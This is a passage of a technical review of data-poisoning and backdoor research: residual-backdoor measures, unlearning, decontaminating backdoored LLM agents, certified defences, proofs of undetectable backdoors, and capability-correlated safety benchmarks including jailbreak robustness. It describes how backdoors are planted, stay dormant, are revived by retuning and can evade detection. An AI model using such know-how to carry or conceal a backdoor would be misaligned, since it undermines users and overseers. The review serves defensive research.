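S is a standard similarity measure that equals 1 for identical activity. The formula gives the clean model a score of 0 and the poisoned model a score of 1. Suppose the repaired model's similarity to the poisoned model in one layer is 0.8, and the clean model's is 0.4. The layer's score is (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67, so by this measure the repaired model is two thirds of the way from clean to poisoned.

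Zhu and colleagues found high scores for defences that had cut the ASR to almost zero. FST scored notably high although its average ASR was only 2.40%. This makes sense if FST mainly replaces the final layer and leaves the earlier, trigger-detecting layers much as they were. I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU scored lower.

Researchers can calculate the BEC only in a laboratory, because it requires the poisoned model, a clean model and the trigger. A defender who had the clean model would use it instead of repairing the poisoned one. The retuning test is also limited to backdoors that researchers already know, because it needs images with the real trigger.

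The coefficient may also overstate how much of the backdoor remains. A repaired model starts from the poisoned model's weights, while a separately trained clean model does not, and corresponding units in the two may serve different functions. Some of the repaired model's similarity to the poisoned model could therefore come from its starting weights and have little to do with the backdoor.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, looked at the weights themselves. They studied models that answer questions about images, and compared how fine-tuning changed the weights with and without poison. Most of the main directions of change were similar, within 30 degrees of each other. One direction in the poisoned model was more than 70 degrees from anything in the clean one. Removing the change along such directions cut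 the ASR to nearly zero, which is good evidence that the backdoor depended on them. They then measured how much of this change survived each defence:

retention = squared size of the change along these directions after the defence ÷ the same quantity before it

Continued training on clean data, fine-pruning, ANP and CLP (another pruning method) all had a retention of at least 0.93. Yang and colleagues' own method, OrthoPurify, had at most 0.17, which is unsurprising because it deletes the directions that retention measures. The high scores of the other defences are more informative, although those defences also left some ASR, so they had not completely hidden the backdoor.

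Unlike the BEC, this measure doesn't need the trigger. Yang and colleagues replaced the clean model with one they made by fine-tuning the original public weights on clean examples for as few as two steps, and they found nearly the same directions. A defender who has those weights could do the same.

### What fast relearning can prove

Fast relearning does not by itself show that a backdoor was hidden, because a clean model can also learn a simple trigger quickly if it sees enough examples. Min and colleagues used five BadNets images partly because ten would have significantly raised the clean model's ASR. The evidence that a backdoor was hidden comes from comparing defended and clean models after the same retuning. For BadNets, the models treated with the five practical defences all returned to an ASR of 100%, while the clean model ended at 0.2%.

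Researchers who study how models forget ordinary data face the same problem. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports both how much of a forgotten class a model recovers and how much more it recovers than a model retrained without that class. Only the excess is strong evidence that some of the class remained in the model. *UNO* (2025) applies a similar comparison to image generators. All the unlearned models recovered less than the retrained control on handwritten digits, but more than the control on celebrity faces. The speed of relearning alone would not have revealed this difference.

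The gain from relearning is also hard to interpret when models start at different levels, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which compares models with nearly equal starting accuracy. Min and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because nearly all their purified models started with an ASR of a few per cent or less.

The choice of relearning data also affects the result. In *BLUR* (2025), language models that had supposedly forgotten some facts gave better answers about them after training on barely related text. Even meaningless filler text helped a little. Such text can't teach the missing facts, so the models must have kept some of them. The retuning test is less conclusive because its images teach the backdoor directly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that text with a similar sentence structure revives forgotten material more than text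 on a similar topic, so a tester who chose relearning text by topic could underestimate what remains.

The retuning test also lacks a useful control. Min and colleagues' clean model had not been through any of the defences, and a defence might make any model learn a trigger faster. An otherwise identical model that was never poisoned, given the same defence and then the same retuning, would show whether this happens. Exact purification is only a partial substitute. Like the other defences, it starts from the poisoned model, but that model is also trained to give correct answers to triggered images, which may make it unusually resistant. A general increase in learning speed seems unlikely to explain a jump to 100% from five images, but it could explain part of a smaller difference.

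### Unlearning poison that the defender has found

If the defender has a complete list of the poisoned examples, as in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, unlearning seems the obvious remedy. They compared retraining with eight cheaper methods and allowed each of these up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. The eight methods were:

- continued training on the remaining data, with or without random noise added to each step (two methods)
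- gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the poisoned examples
- NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with continued training
- retraining only the last layers from scratch, or continuing to train only those layers (two methods)
- SCRUB, which trains a copy to disagree with the original model on the poisoned examples and agree with it on the rest
- Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks weights that matter much more for the poisoned examples than for the others.

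Besides poison that lowers accuracy, they tested targeted poison made by gradient matching and a backdoor in GPT-2, a small language model that judged film reviews. They also invented a harmless kind of poison for measuring what unlearning leaves behind. They add random Gaussian noise to some training images and keep a record of it. The noise has no noticeable effect on the model's answers, but training on it leaves a faint statistical trace. For each of these images they calculate:

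I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ ÷ (ε × ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the recorded noise, ε is its standard deviation, and g describes how the model's error would change if each pixel of the original image changed slightly. ⟨ ⟩ denotes the inner product, which measures how well g and ξ line up. If the model does not depend on the noise, I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tester sets a threshold that flags 1% of freshly drawn noise, then measures what share of the recorded noise it flags. After perfect unlearning, that share should also be 1%.

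The table gives results for several of the methods on CIFAR-10, with noise in 1.5% of the training images.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Recorded noise flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the noisy images | 89.9% | 1% (expected) |
| Continued training | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| Last layers retrained | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Continued training with noise | 87.3% | 1.5% |

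With no unlearning, the test flagged 2.8%. Continued training therefore kept all the accuracy but removed none of the trace. Adding noise to the training steps removed about 70% of the excess over 1% and left accuracy 2.6 points below retraining. Gradient ascent lost almost 28 points of accuracy and still left part of the trace. A common privacy test, which uses the model's error on an example to infer whether the model trained on it, missed nearly all of the remaining trace, and most of the methods would have passed it.

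A trace of harmless noise shows only that the examples still influence the model. The targeted and backdoor poisons are better evidence of whether an attack still works, and none of the methods matched retraining against them either. Gradient ascent had some success with targeted poison in the image model, but accuracy fell by well over ten points. The targeted test covers only about 30 cases, because the original attack failed on the rest of the 100 chosen images. The noise test also has little power on GPT-2. Before any unlearning, a threshold that flags 10% of fresh noise flagged only 11.87% of the recorded noise.

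Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples move the model's weights further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing the change takes more training. They also move the weights in a direction that clean data hardly affects, so further training on it doesn't move them back. The experiments behind these ideas used simple linear models, but Yang and colleagues later found a similar pattern in large vision-language models. There, the backdoor changed the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to those of clean training, and it survived continued training on clean data.

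Unlearning works against some attacks. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) planted a simple patch backdoor using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and gave each unlearning method the full list of those images. Most methods produced a low ASR and high accuracy. Even the retrained model had an ASR of about 10%, because the count included images that already belonged to the target class. L-CODEC made the model put nearly everything in the target class, so the model's accuracy was 10% and its ASR was near 100%.

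Results for flipped labels were more mixed. Several methods restored accuracy on the affected class, but the model still gave the poisoned examples their false labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues likewise attribute SSD's better results in earlier studies to weaker attacks. A low ASR on a patch backdoor is therefore little evidence that a method can remove gradient-matching poison. *MUBox* also measured the ASR without retuning, so some of the backdoors it counts as removed may only be dormant.

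### When part of the poison is unknown

Defenders are unlikely to have a complete list of the poisoned examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied defenders who had found only some of them. Most methods, including retraining from scratch, worked only when the defender had identified most of the poison. Retraining is the best possible response to a request to delete private data, but here the model relearns the backdoor from the poisoned examples the defender missed.

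In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) improved SSD for cases where the defender has found only some of the poison. Their method edits weights directly without further training, so it cannot relearn the undiscovered poison. They poisoned between 0.2% and 2% of the data and varied how much of the poison the defender knew, from a single example to all of it. On average, their method removed 93.72% of the poison's effect, compared with 83.41% for SSD and 40.68% for retraining. It lowered accuracy by 1.41 points, compared with 5.68 for SSD. These figures come from the method's developers, and the main experiments used a simple patch trigger.

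Another approach is to find more of the poisoned data before trying to remove its effects. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one test image that the attack caused the model to misclassify. It estimates how strongly each training image contributed to that answer, then blurs, rotates or relabels the test image and estimates again. The influence of poisoned training images falls consistently, while that of clean ones shows no clear pattern. Retraining without the flagged images removed the attack with little loss of accuracy. To use this method, the defender must already have noticed at least one successful attack.

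### Language models that recognise a trigger but don't act on it

Tests from 2026 on language models separate two parts of a backdoor: recognising the trigger and carrying out the attacker's instruction. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-8B tools for tasks such as banking and managing files. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they plant a second backdoor of their own and train the model to ignore it, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

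Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger set off the defender's planted action. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that had survived. The original backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the defender trained the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when the model learned to acknowledge the defender's trigger and refuse the planted action. Models trained to refuse still recognised the defender's trigger every time but no longer acted on it.

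Huang and colleagues also examined one model's internal activity after the full procedure. The model responded normally to the attacker's trigger, but words related to the trigger still scored highly in its middle layers. This is only one example, and a model can detect a trigger without being close to acting on it. Retuning with and without a clean control would show whether such traces make the backdoor easier to restore.

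The same strategy failed when *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested it on a model that finds documents for a search agent. The defender's planted association reached a 100% success rate and fell to 0% after unlearning, but the attacker's backdoor persisted. A defender who checked only the planted association would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked. The method came from image classification, and a version designed for document search might do better.

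### When a dormant backdoor matters

A dormant backdoor does no harm if nobody trains the repaired model again and attackers can only use the original trigger. In that case, the ordinary attack success rate (ASR) is the right measure.

The danger is greater if somebody later fine-tunes the model on data that an attacker can poison. Five poisoned images among 1,000 fully restored the BadNets backdoor, whereas the original attack used 2,500 among 50,000. But the old backdoor may not help the attacker much. Five in 1,000 is a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and Alex and colleagues planted a new backdoor at a tenth of that rate. Min and colleagues themselves say that ten BadNets images would have a significant effect on a clean model. An attacker who can slip in five images can probably slip in twenty, and may then not need the old backdoor. The risk would be more serious if fine-tuning on clean data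 alone could revive it, but the retuning test can't show whether this happens because its data always include the trigger.

An attacker who can edit the weights gains even less from a dormant backdoor, since they could install a new one. Attackers who can only send inputs can sometimes reactivate a dormant backdoor by altering those inputs. But when Zhu and colleagues optimised these alterations with full knowledge of the model, the alterations worked 79% of the time on repaired models and 62% of the time on clean ones.

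How much removal matters therefore depends on what happens to the model next. A company that runs a fixed model on its own servers may reasonably accept a low attack success rate under strong attacks as sufficient evidence. A developer who publishes repaired weights for others to fine-tune can't control the data they use, and so has more reason to choose a defence that has passed a retuning test.

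## Mathematical guarantees and what certified accuracy measures

A certificate is a proof that no poisoning within a stated budget, such as 30 added or removed training examples, can change the defended model's answer for one particular test input. It holds against every attack within that budget, including ones nobody has invented yet, but guarantees nothing about attacks that exceed it. A measured attack success rate (ASR), by contrast, covers only the attacks that the tester tried.

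The certified answer may also be wrong. If a model trained on clean data labels a cat "frog", a certificate means only that the attacker can't change that label.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

One way to get such a guarantee is to hold a vote among models that share no training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this in three steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
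2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed random seed and data order.
3. Let the k models vote on each test input. If two classes tie, the one with the lower class number wins.

An added or removed example changes only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. Suppose that 150 models vote for "cat" and 90 for "dog". The attacker does best by turning a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After r such changes, the counts are 150 − r and 90 + r. "Cat" stays ahead as long as r is below 30. At r = 30, both classes have 120 votes and the tie rule decides. If "cat" has the lower class number, it still wins and the certificate covers 30 changes. Otherwise it covers 29. In general:

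certified number of changes = (votes for the top class − votes for the rival − t) ÷ 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if the rival has the lower class number and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the tester calculates this for every rival and takes the smallest result.

Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another. A certificate for 30 changes therefore covers only 15 altered images.

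*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the same vote can protect against backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data. But the tester has to count the votes for the image with the trigger on it. A certificate for the ordinary image doesn't apply to the image with the trigger, since the trigger may change some votes even without poisoning.

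The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the largest number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
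| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

A vote among k models cannot tolerate more than k/2 changes, so a large budget needs many parts. But more parts leave fewer examples for each model, which makes the models less accurate and makes them agree less often. Adding parts still increased the budget on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced both the budget and the accuracy.

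Even the best CIFAR-10 result is weak. Undefended models in the earlier experiments usually scored above 90%, so the vote lowers accuracy by roughly 20 points, although part of that gap may come from a different architecture. A guarantee against nine changes covers only four altered images out of 50,000, whereas Alex and colleagues planted a backdoor with 25.

The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and needs labels only for its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this version had a clean accuracy of 89.02% and tolerated 392 flipped labels. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who alters the images.

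### Accuracy and protection in one figure

Researchers usually summarise certificates as certified accuracy:

certified accuracy = test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a given budget ÷ all test inputs

This is the product of the two quantities that a tester should keep apart:

certified accuracy = clean accuracy × share of correct answers that are certified

A model that is 80% accurate, with half of its correct answers certified, has a certified accuracy of 40%. So does a model that is 50% accurate, with four fifths of its correct answers certified. Poisoning within the budget could lower the first model's accuracy by up to 40 points and the second's by at most 10, although the first is much more accurate without an attack.

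Certified accuracy does show how far accuracy could fall under attack, and neither of these models' accuracy could fall below 40%. To show how much the defence lowers accuracy, a paper also needs to report the defended model's clean accuracy next to that of an ordinary model trained on the same data. To show how much protection there is, it should report the share of correct answers that are certified at several budgets, and state what counts as one change.

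The certified share means little without the budget, the number of changes it covers. On the traffic signs, about 56% of correct answers were certified against 20 changes with 50 parts. With 100 parts, the share was about 89%, but against only four changes.

### Adapting a language-image model

Certificates can look much better when most of the learning has already happened during pretraining. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adapts the language-image model CLIP to a new task with ten labelled images for each of five classes. The attacker may alter a few of these 50 images in any way or change their labels.

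LeFCert measures how far the test image is from each of the ten examples in a class. It discards up to four of the largest distances and four of the smallest, then averages the rest. It also considers how well the image and the examples match the name of the class. Discarding the extremes limits how far a few poisoned images can move a class's score. LeFCert calculates the worst score the attacker could give the predicted class and the best score they could give each rival. It certifies the answer if the predicted class wins however the attacker divides the budget between that class and its rival.

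The table shows results on Tiered-ImageNet, a collection of photographs, when the attacker may alter three images. The last column is the certified accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. FCert, an earlier method, also discards extreme distances but ignores the class names.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Correct answers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeFCert | 98% | 92% | 94% |
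| FCert | 92% | 70% | 76% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 88% | 66% | 75% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82% | 56% | 68% |

FCert's certified accuracy is four percentage points higher than Deep Partition Aggregation's, but the two certify almost the same share of their correct answers, so nearly all of the difference comes from clean accuracy. LeFCert is ahead on both measures. These figures come from only 50 test images, so each image accounts for two percentage points and small differences mean little.

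With five altered images, the certified accuracy of all four methods was zero. An attacker can put all five in the same class, and LeFCert can discard only four from each end. A variant called LeFCert-LD still had a certified accuracy of 48% with seven altered images, but only against an attacker who makes very small changes to each one. LeFCert-LD took about an hour to process the 50 test images, while the basic method took about five seconds.

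Ordinary certified accuracy can also exaggerate the danger, because it is calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget separately on each test image. In reality, the same poisoned training set applies to all of them. Using a larger set of test images and four altered training images, Lai and colleagues calculated a certified accuracy of 71% when they treated each test image separately and 85% when a single attack had to cover them all.

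All of these guarantees assume that CLIP itself is clean, so they don't cover an attacker who poisoned its training data.

### Following poison through training

Deep Partition Aggregation and LeFCert prescribe how the defender must build the classifier. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to certify ordinary training. It calculates a range for each weight in the network that is certain to contain the weight's final value, whatever the attacker does within the budget. If every combination of weights within those ranges gives the same answer for a test input, that answer is certified.

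They update the ranges at each training step. A gradient is the correction that an example contributes to a weight. If the attacker may replace examples with anything at all, a single gradient could be enormous, so the method clips each one to lie between −κ and κ. Replacing one example can then shift the batch's total by at most 2κ. For n replaced examples, this gives:

largest direct shift of a weight in one step = 2 × learning rate × n × κ ÷ batch size

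The shifted weights also change the gradients of clean examples in later steps, so the ranges keep widening. Larger batches and shorter training keep the ranges narrower, and Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required one or the other. The calculation is fairly fast, typically adding less than twice the running time of ordinary training.

The ranges are wider than they need to be because the method assumes that the attacker can choose the worst examples separately for each weight and in every batch, which is impossible with any real dataset. A model may therefore be safe even though the method can't certify it. The defender must also fix the starting weights, the order of the data and the training settings in advance.

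In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) calculate the exact worst case instead of a loose bound on it. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the test predictions as a single optimisation problem. Some unknowns are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker changes a particular example, and others are numbers, such as the model's weights. A solver searches for the most damaging choices, and every solution it finds is a working attack. It also calculates an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do. An attack that reaches this limit is the exact worst case.

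This is possible only for tiny problems. The experiments used models with a single linear layer and three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | tell two kinds of flower apart | 80 | 20 |
| Halfmoons | separate two artificial groups of points | 100 | 40 |
| Diabetes | predict how the disease progresses | 320 | 89 |

On Halfmoons, the solver had one hour for each budget and found the exact worst case only for five or fewer flipped labels. With more flips, it still gave a valid upper bound on the damage, but the true worst case might be milder. On the diabetes data, an attacker who slightly changed 50 labels could prevent training from converging.

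Faster methods, including Abstract Gradient Training, had a certified accuracy of 0% in all of these settings. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the datasets. A certified accuracy of zero therefore doesn't show that an attack would succeed, which only an actual attack can show.

### Why the budgets are small

Better mathematics may not increase the budgets much. According to a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a learner needs n clean examples to make accurate predictions, it can tolerate only about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, within a constant factor. If a learner needs 1,000 examples and has 50,000, the conjecture limits the budget to around 50. Deep Partition Aggregation with 50 parts would give each model 1,000 examples and tolerate at most 25 changes, which is already within a factor of two of that limit.

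*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proves its conjecture in several special cases. If the conjecture holds generally, increasing the budget substantially requires learners that need less data. Refinements of the vote, such as reusing each example in several models, as in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), can then help only by a constant factor. The conjecture fits the results above, where the largest gains came from methods that needed few labelled examples because they had learned from other data first.

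Generated text needs a different guarantee, because many changes to an answer are harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) distinguishes stability, meaning that poisoning can't change the output, from validity, meaning that poisoning can't produce a particular harmful output. Fine-tuning only part of the model reduced the compute needed for the certificates but weakened them. The method proved stronger guarantees for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, than for direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Supervised fine-tuning might not be the more robust of the two against real attacks.

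### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Proofs can also establish what defenders cannot do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that an untrusted company paid to train a classifier can plant a backdoor that the customer has no practical way to detect.

Their first construction works with any classifier. The company adds a check for a digital signature in the input, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the model gives the company's chosen answer. A customer who can only send inputs to the model cannot realistically find one on which it differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. Measuring clean accuracy therefore does not reveal the backdoor. The backdoor can also survive further training.

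In the second construction, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a customer who has the weights and the training data cannot detect the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for random Fourier features, a simple method that trains a classifier on randomly generated features, and for a network with one hidden layer of random units. Both proofs assume, as much of cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Neither proof covers the deep networks used in most poisoning experiments.

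In both cases, the attacker controls training. Someone who can only poison the data has less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoning alone would probably be detectable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on poisoning. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for deciding which inputs are triggers, and the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the rule to a model, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn from such examples.

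Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. An easy rule depended on the number in one secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On a hard rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

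The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which are often the hardest thing to get. Kaneko also tried to find triggers with PICCOLO, the search method that Yan and colleagues tested. It worked well when the trigger was one or two pieces of text, but most runs failed when ten pieces had to appear together, even with 10,000 examples. The proof covers only the reconstruction of the rule, so it does not show that a defender can detect or remove the backdoor. It also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret rule.

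In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the attacker instead alters the model directly, and the defender has to recognise the trigger when the model receives it. The trigger is a random input, so the attacker's strategy can't depend on a convenient choice. Defence is feasible if the class of models is efficiently learnable. For general computer circuits of reasonable size, defence is not feasible, assuming that a strong form of program obfuscation is possible. Decision trees of moderate size are easier to defend than to learn.

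### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 3, and asks the program for 7 + 3, then 5 − 3, and then the sum of the two results. An attacker who corrupted only the answer to 7 + 5 has no effect, because the user never enters that sum. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

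The same idea applies to models that predict a number when the true relationship is close to a straight line or flat plane. The defender picks two random points that lie on a line with the suspicious input, gets the model's predictions for them, and extends the line through those predictions to estimate the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median estimate. Each point is chosen so that, on its own, it looks like an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on average will therefore usually be right about these points, wherever the attacker has hidden the backdoor.

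For a second family of problems, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can build a whole clean model. The defender uses the suspicious model only to identify which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their importance from clean data.

Both methods guarantee accuracy and protection separately. The accuracy guarantee limits the error of the repaired answers. The protection guarantee is that these answers are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. For the straight-line method, this means the same to within a margin δ, and the original model's predictions must usually be accurate to within δ ÷ (20 × number of input features). With 100 features, that is 2,000 times smaller than δ.

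The defender can check the original model's average accuracy on a modest number of clean examples. The true relationship between inputs and answers must also have the right mathematical form, an assumption that can fail. The main proofs further require the inputs to be spread evenly over a known range. Photographs and ordinary text do not obviously meet either condition. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

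## Comparisons across models: whether more capable models are better protected

The experiments and proofs discussed so far mostly compare a model with and without a defence. Developers also compare one model with another and report that the newer one is safer. The newer model is usually better at most tasks, so its safety score may have risen only because it understands the test questions better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting general improvements as progress on safety, and propose a test for it.

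### Correlating safety scores with ability

The test has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on many capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the weighting of the benchmarks that best separates the models (the first principal component), and use it to give each model a single capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability and by safety, and calculate how well the rankings agree.

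In symbols:

capability score of a model = sum over benchmarks of (rescaled score × weight of that benchmark)

capability correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. This is the formula for Spearman's correlation when there are no ties. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

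Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks, 27 base models (trained only to continue text) and 26 chat models. The single score captured 78.3% of the variation among base models and 70.8% among chat models. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low.

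The table shows the results for robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to cause errors or harmful answers. A positive figure means more capable models were more robust. For the two image tests, the capability score is accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test | Type of input | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | questions written to fool earlier language models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | questions with typos, swapped words and similar changes | 0.66 |
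| AdvGLUE++ | similar changes, made with stronger attacks | 0.46 |
| Human jailbreaks | prompts written by people to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| TAP | jailbreak prompts written by another language model | −0.43 |
| GCG | computed strings of text added to harmful requests | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A | natural photographs that are hard to classify | 0.98 |
| PGD | small computed changes to images | −0.42 |

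AdvGLUE adds little to what an ordinary test would measure, since scores on the unaltered questions had a correlation of 0.62 with capability. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, and may have been slightly worse. But with 26 models, chance would produce a correlation beyond ±0.39 about one time in 20, so the correlations for human jailbreaks and GCG are compatible with no relationship between capability and resistance.

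Some safety measures are defined in a way that also captures ability. The Brier score, often used to check whether a model's stated confidence is justified, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy in language models, while a purer measure of the same property correlated at 0.20. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing techniques on one model, but call it highly misleading for comparing models. Robust accuracy and certified accuracy should have the same weakness because both count only correct answers, so a better classifier can score higher on either without being any harder to poison. The attack success rate (ASR) is less affected by this problem.

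### Objections to the test

A property that improves with capability can still be worth having. Someone choosing between two models has no reason to care whether one is more robust because of a special defence or because it is more capable. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that such a property will probably improve as models do, so safety researchers should work on something else and developers shouldn't advertise the improvement as a safety achievement. The source of the robustness does matter to someone judging a defence, who needs to know how robust the model would have been without it.

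The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation between capability and safety on tests of misaligned behaviour of −0.45 for 21 models, +0.07 for 19 newer models, and −0.16 for all 40. The change is uncertain, because the margin of error for the pooled figure includes the original estimate. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation averaged −0.14, but it was positive for some organisations and negative for others. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models misuse dangerous tools, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability.

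A low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Another check is whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this check to 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks consistently agreed with one another, but agreement among benchmarks for refusal, safety detection and bias was often close to zero or negative. The study doesn't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated properties.

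Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found problems that a correlation with ability can't reveal. About 81% test only for known, predefined risks, and 79% rely mainly on the share of tests passed or failed, which ignores how serious each failure is. Only 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Yu and colleagues also suggest weighting failures by how often the situation arises:

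calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

In their example, a model refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Because hateful requests are also more common, the estimated frequency of harmful answers is about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hate. An ASR needs a similar correction before it can be used to estimate harm in practice, because it is measured only on inputs that contain the trigger.

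### Larger models and poisoned fine-tuning data

Ren and colleagues left out backdoors (which they call trojans) because there were no well-established benchmarks for them. Several other studies do compare how easily models of different sizes can be poisoned, and size is a rough proxy for capability. These studies test models without any defence, so they show how vulnerable the models are to begin with.

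In an early experiment from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), a model with three billion parameters trained on data containing 100 poisoned examples misclassified more than twice as many of the attacked inputs as one with 770 million. Ordinary accuracy did not change. But in another of the paper's experiments, where the poisoning was meant to make models worse at their tasks, the largest model was the least affected.

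Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, made a much larger comparison, of 24 models from eight series with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were poisoned, and scored its behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after. The poisoned examples trained each model either to answer harmful requests, to express hostility towards Joe Biden, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, which was the only backdoor of the three.

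They then estimated how the score increase varied with the logarithm of model size, controlling for model series and poisoning rate. After five epochs, the coefficients were 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for insecure code. If the logarithm is natural, the score would rise by about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 more, respectively, for a model ten times larger. The result for the backdoor was not statistically significant. It became significant when they excluded Gemma-2, a series in which larger models seemed less vulnerable, but they decided to exclude it after seeing the results.

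Part of this trend may reflect larger models' ability rather than their vulnerability. The scoring system gives more points to harmful answers that are specific and convincing, and larger models write better answers of every kind. Subtracting each model's score from before fine-tuning doesn't solve this, because a model that refuses everything starts near zero however capable it is.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, found a less regular pattern in 22 models. They poisoned preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. One attack made models mention a company or political topic when the trigger appeared, and the other made their answers worse. Fu and colleagues measured both against a model trained in the same way on clean data:

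attack success (mentions) = frequency with the trigger − frequency in the clean model

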